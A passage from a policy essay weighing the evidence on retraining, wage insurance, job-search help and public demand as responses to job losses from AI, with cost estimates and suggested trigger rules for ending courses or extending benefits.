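Not everyone accepts that the evidence is this strong. The What Works Clearinghouse, an American government service that reviews education research, credited Year Up and Project Quest, a healthcare programme in San Antonio, with only one or two positive effects each. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* responds that some of the clearinghouse's rules are arbitrary and that it left out newer reports with better long-term results. Success also depends on the provider. One of the four organisations in WorkAdvance, a trial that included Per Scholas, hardly raised earnings.

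These programmes would be hard to offer to everyone who loses a job to AI. They mostly served low-income adults, and the Per Scholas participants were about 31 on average. Providers selected applicants who could finish the course but were not so qualified that they could easily find work without it, so they might reject a 52-year-old insurance clerk as overqualified. Per Scholas also trained people for jobs such as help-desk technician, and NITI Aayog now expects AI to take over most first-line support work. An occupation that is short of workers when a course opens can therefore become exposed to AI during its graduates' careers.

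### Workers in jobs exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied federal trainees whose previous occupations involved many tasks that AI could do, such as customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help, for a total of 108,215 pairs. After their courses, trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Those who aimed for an occupation highly exposed to AI gained about $1,040, or 29 per cent less.

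In a revised version of the paper with data to 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that the quarterly gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and less to courses that teach skills for working with AI.

These gains are far larger than the randomised trial would suggest, and there are reasons to discount them. Caseworkers decide who gets training and may choose the people most likely to succeed, and matching cannot fully correct for this. The first version included only people with earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three after it, so it left out people who trained and then remained unemployed. Only 22 per cent of the training records had the necessary occupation codes. The gains were also concentrated in years when employers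 were short of workers. Office hiring in 2026 is much weaker, so a clerk who retrains now may gain less.

In the research behind the 29 per cent penalty, an "AI-intensive" occupation is one whose tasks AI could do, whether or not anyone in it builds or supervises AI. The penalty is therefore a reason for caution about moving from one exposed office job to another, but it is little help in deciding whether someone should train as an AI engineer.

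### A nine-month course for a shrinking role

A role can shrink while people are still training for it. For example, if demand for a new role halves every 12 months, the share of the original demand left after *t* months is 0.5 to the power of *t*/12. When a nine-month course that starts today ends, 59 per cent of today's demand will be left, and a year later 30 per cent will be left.

The table compares this rate with a decline of 37 per cent a year, the fall in TikTok's count of European moderators during 2025.

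| Time since the course began | Demand left if it halves each year | Demand left if it falls 37 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 82 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 9 months | 59 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 21 months | 30 per cent | 45 per cent |

In practice, retraining takes longer than the course itself. In the federal trial, people who completed training typically enrolled about three months after entering the programme and finished five months later. If a college spent a year designing a nine-month course, its first students would graduate after 21 months, when 30 per cent of the demand is left.

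Vacancies may disappear even faster than jobs. If a quarter of an employer's staff leave each year and it needs half as many people next year, it has no reason to recruit anyone. New graduates would also compete with experienced people who had just lost the same job.

A trainee also needs time to recover the cost. Someone who gives up $10,000 in pay, as the trade programme's trainees did, and then gains $1,470 a quarter needs almost seven quarters of work to break even. With a nine-month course, they break even more than two years after starting, when demand in the illustration has fallen to about 18 per cent. This is only a rough estimate because the pay loss and the later gain come from different programmes, but it shows why short courses suit uncertain roles.

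### Four ways to spend the money

A government can train people for a named new role, teach skills that many jobs use, train people for occupations that already have shortages, or offer support that does not depend on a forecast.

| Strategy | Cost per person | Who gains most | What happens if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named new role | Similar to other vocational courses, plus lost pay | People who already have most of the qualifications | The title disappears and narrow skills may be hard to sell |
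| Skills useful in many jobs | Low if the course is short | People with a job in which to use them | Little is lost, but pay may not rise |
| Existing shortage occupations | About $8,000 at Per Scholas, plus lost pay | People who pass the screening and live near the employers | The shortage ends, or AI reaches the occupation |
| Support that needs no forecast | Up to $10,000 for American wage insurance, much of it recovered in taxes and lower benefits | Depends on the type of support | Wage insurance pays nothing if people cannot find work |

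Costs vary widely within each row. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, put average training spending under Trade Adjustment Assistance at $13,623 per participant, compared with $2,861 for services under the ordinary federal programme for laid-off workers.

Training workers for a named new role is the riskiest choice. The record of prompt engineers and content moderators suggests that a college should open such a course only when several employers have agreed to hire from it. Waiting can mean that students miss the higher pay that new work tends to offer while few people can do it. But a college that waits six months for hiring data can still train people if the role grows, whereas students cannot get back nine months spent training for a role that has vanished.

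Using spreadsheets, writing clearly and checking an AI model's output are useful skills in many jobs. The evidence that courses in these skills raise pay is weaker than their popularity suggests. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues classified training as "general" based on the occupation trainees were aiming for, without observing what the courses taught. Their results support moving into less exposed occupations more than they support taking generic courses. General skills also help people who already have a job more than those who are looking for one.

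Training for existing shortage occupations has the strongest evidence, which comes from the sector trials. Katz and colleagues argue that employers provide too little training in transferable skills because a rival can hire the worker afterwards, which gives governments a reason to pay for it. The number of local vacancies limits how many people this training can help. If a hospital group needs 40 technicians, training 400 people leaves most of them without the job they trained for.

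Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one, so it doesn't require predicting which jobs will appear. The American scheme covered half the gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000, and did not require training. A worker who went from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used records of 76,500 people to compare workers just above and below 50, the age at which they became eligible for wage insurance subsidies. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years. Over four years, not counting the subsidy, they earned over $18,000 more than workers who just missed out, who earned about $68,600. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The government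 spent less on the subsidies than it saved in unemployment benefits and gained in taxes together.

The effect of wage insurance on employment disappeared after four years, and eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry. Wage insurance therefore limits the damage of job loss without moving people into growing fields. A much larger scheme might also help its members partly at the expense of other job seekers, which this comparison could not show. A scheme's rules also affect its results. A Canadian trial had modest effects, partly because participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few people took up a German scheme that required them to apply before starting the new job. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found that wage insurance and the trade programme's training may have similar long-run effects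 in Virginia. This favours wage insurance, because the training keeps people out of work for two years.

Longer unemployment benefits help cover living costs while someone looks for work or studies. Hyman's research on the trade programme suggests that the lasting gains came from training rather than the benefits. Hyman also found no sign that the benefits led people to put off looking for work. Judging by the results for advisers in the randomised trial, paying for job-search help has a better record than longer benefits or federal training grants, but its effect depends on there being vacancies.

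Governments also have to decide whom to help first. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) scores occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million people in the occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million are poorly placed to change jobs. Training all 6.1 million at Per Scholas's cost per person would take about $49 billion, while the two federal programmes in the randomised trial received about $2 billion in 2015. Even if only one in ten of these workers lost their jobs, training those who did would cost more than twice that budget.

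Given these costs, a sensible approach is to offer most displaced workers advisers and wage insurance quickly, then fund courses for those who are unlikely to find comparable work without one. The scores describe occupations, though, so an individual paralegal or secretary may be much better or worse placed than the average.

### When to change course

A retraining plan can still work after a bad forecast if planners decide in advance what evidence would lead them to end it. Vacancy counts are available soonest, but they need careful interpretation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes research in which job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and fitted the rise in interest rates better. A college that attributes every fall in advertisements to automation would close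 courses during an ordinary slowdown and might miss the recovery.

Comparing vacancies for one role with all vacancies in the same area removes much of this problem. For example, a college might stop admitting students if a role's vacancies fall 25 per cent more than the local total over two quarters. A role that halves every year loses 29 per cent in six months, so the rule would catch it. A role that declines as fast as TikTok's moderators did in 2025 loses only about 20 per cent in six months, so the college would also need a yearly check. If there are only a dozen local vacancies, a fall of three could easily be chance, and calling the employers would be more informative than counting vacancies.

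The college can then compare its own graduates with trainees in the federal trial, about two in five of whom found work in the occupation they had trained for. That share gives a minimum standard for an expensive new course. The college could also tell from graduates' pay after a year and the hours they work whether a role had turned into occasional contract work.

Income support needs triggers that don't require officials to determine whether AI caused a job loss. A government could extend benefits automatically when people from a particular occupation take much longer than usual to find work, or when their new jobs pay much less. The trade programme required proof of a cause, so the help workers received depended partly on which investigator handled their case.

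Better forecasting data may help with course planning. *AI and the Future of Work Looks Bright*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, calls for "headlight" data that predict how AI will change the demand for skills. AEI is working on such data with Stanford and New York University. Linking local and state records could reveal a decline sooner than national surveys do. Forecasts based on these data would still need checking against hiring, as those of Accenture, Gartner and the World Economic Forum did.

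### Does new work need a planner?

The choice between these strategies depends partly on where people think new work comes from. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the main disputes about AI and jobs concern how quickly companies will adopt AI, how many new jobs it will create, and how soon. Many people who disagree on these points also disagree about what governments can usefully do.

One position is to leave the adjustment to the market. James Pethokoukis of AEI summed it up in the title of a March 2026 article, *New Work in the Age of AI Doesn't Need a Government Planner*, which discusses research by Autor and colleagues. AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* argues that officials lack the detailed, current information to foresee changes like those brought by railways, which destroyed the work of canal boatmen and created jobs managing national shipping networks.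 People closer to customers, it argues, are more likely to notice such changes. It also asks what market failure a government would be correcting if it tried to steer AI. The Cato Institute adds that workers find better jobs when the labour market lets them move easily.

The failed forecasts since 2017 and the American apprenticeship for prompt engineers support this view. But it applies mainly to choosing job titles or technologies, since a government can pay for advisers or wage insurance without knowing which jobs will appear. Employers also hesitate to teach skills that a rival could use, which is a market failure in training. And the new jobs the market creates may not go to displaced workers.

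Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. The trial of federal training partly supports them, since the training grants did not measurably raise earnings. But the advisers in the same programmes did raise earnings, at a profit to taxpayers. The idleness argument is especially weak against wage insurance, which people receive only if they work.

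Another approach is for governments to create demand, since new work has often followed public spending. Autor and colleagues trace new work to particular surges in demand, including the one that came with wartime factories. With this approach, a government does not have to guess job titles. It can order something it needs, such as home care for an ageing population or a better electricity grid, and employers will work out which specialists the work requires. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want AI itself developed in ways that benefit workers, an idea that AEI calls a mirage.

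The wartime example is encouraging, but the effect was small for such enormous spending. Public demand can also create work that nobody wants afterwards. South Korea paid for training data that was sometimes unusable, and the only benefit of an unusable dataset is a few months' wages for the people who labelled it. Governments should therefore buy things that are valuable in themselves, such as home care, which would be useful even if it created no new occupation, and count the jobs as an added benefit. Public demand also creates jobs slowly, so people who have just lost theirs would still need income in the meantime.

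**Retraining plans should allow for AI taking the new tasks too.** People whom the Carnegie Endowment calls the "alarmed" fear that AI will do whole sequences of tasks, and that companies built around AI will put pressure on others to follow. Software has already begun to take over writing prompts and rating answers. If models learn other new tasks within months, they could do so before people finish training for them.

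AEI's *The End of Work?* replies that companies adopt technology more slowly than it improves. New tools have to pass security and legal reviews, managers have to approve budgets, and thousands of employees have to learn new routines. The article also relies on the estimate that 60 per cent of work is new since 1940, which is probably too high. Its point about adoption is stronger, and slow change in translation supports it. But slow adoption delays the loss of old jobs without guaranteeing that people will get the new ones. A new company without old routines also does not face the same delays.

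If the alarmed forecasters are right, three of the four strategies lose much of their value, and so does part of the fourth. Wage insurance and job-search help both assume that there is a job to find, even a worse-paid one. Only income support that doesn't depend on finding a new job would still protect people. Even without accepting the alarming forecast, a government can write rules now that extend benefits when displaced workers stop finding work. If new jobs arrive as AEI expects, those rules would cost very little.
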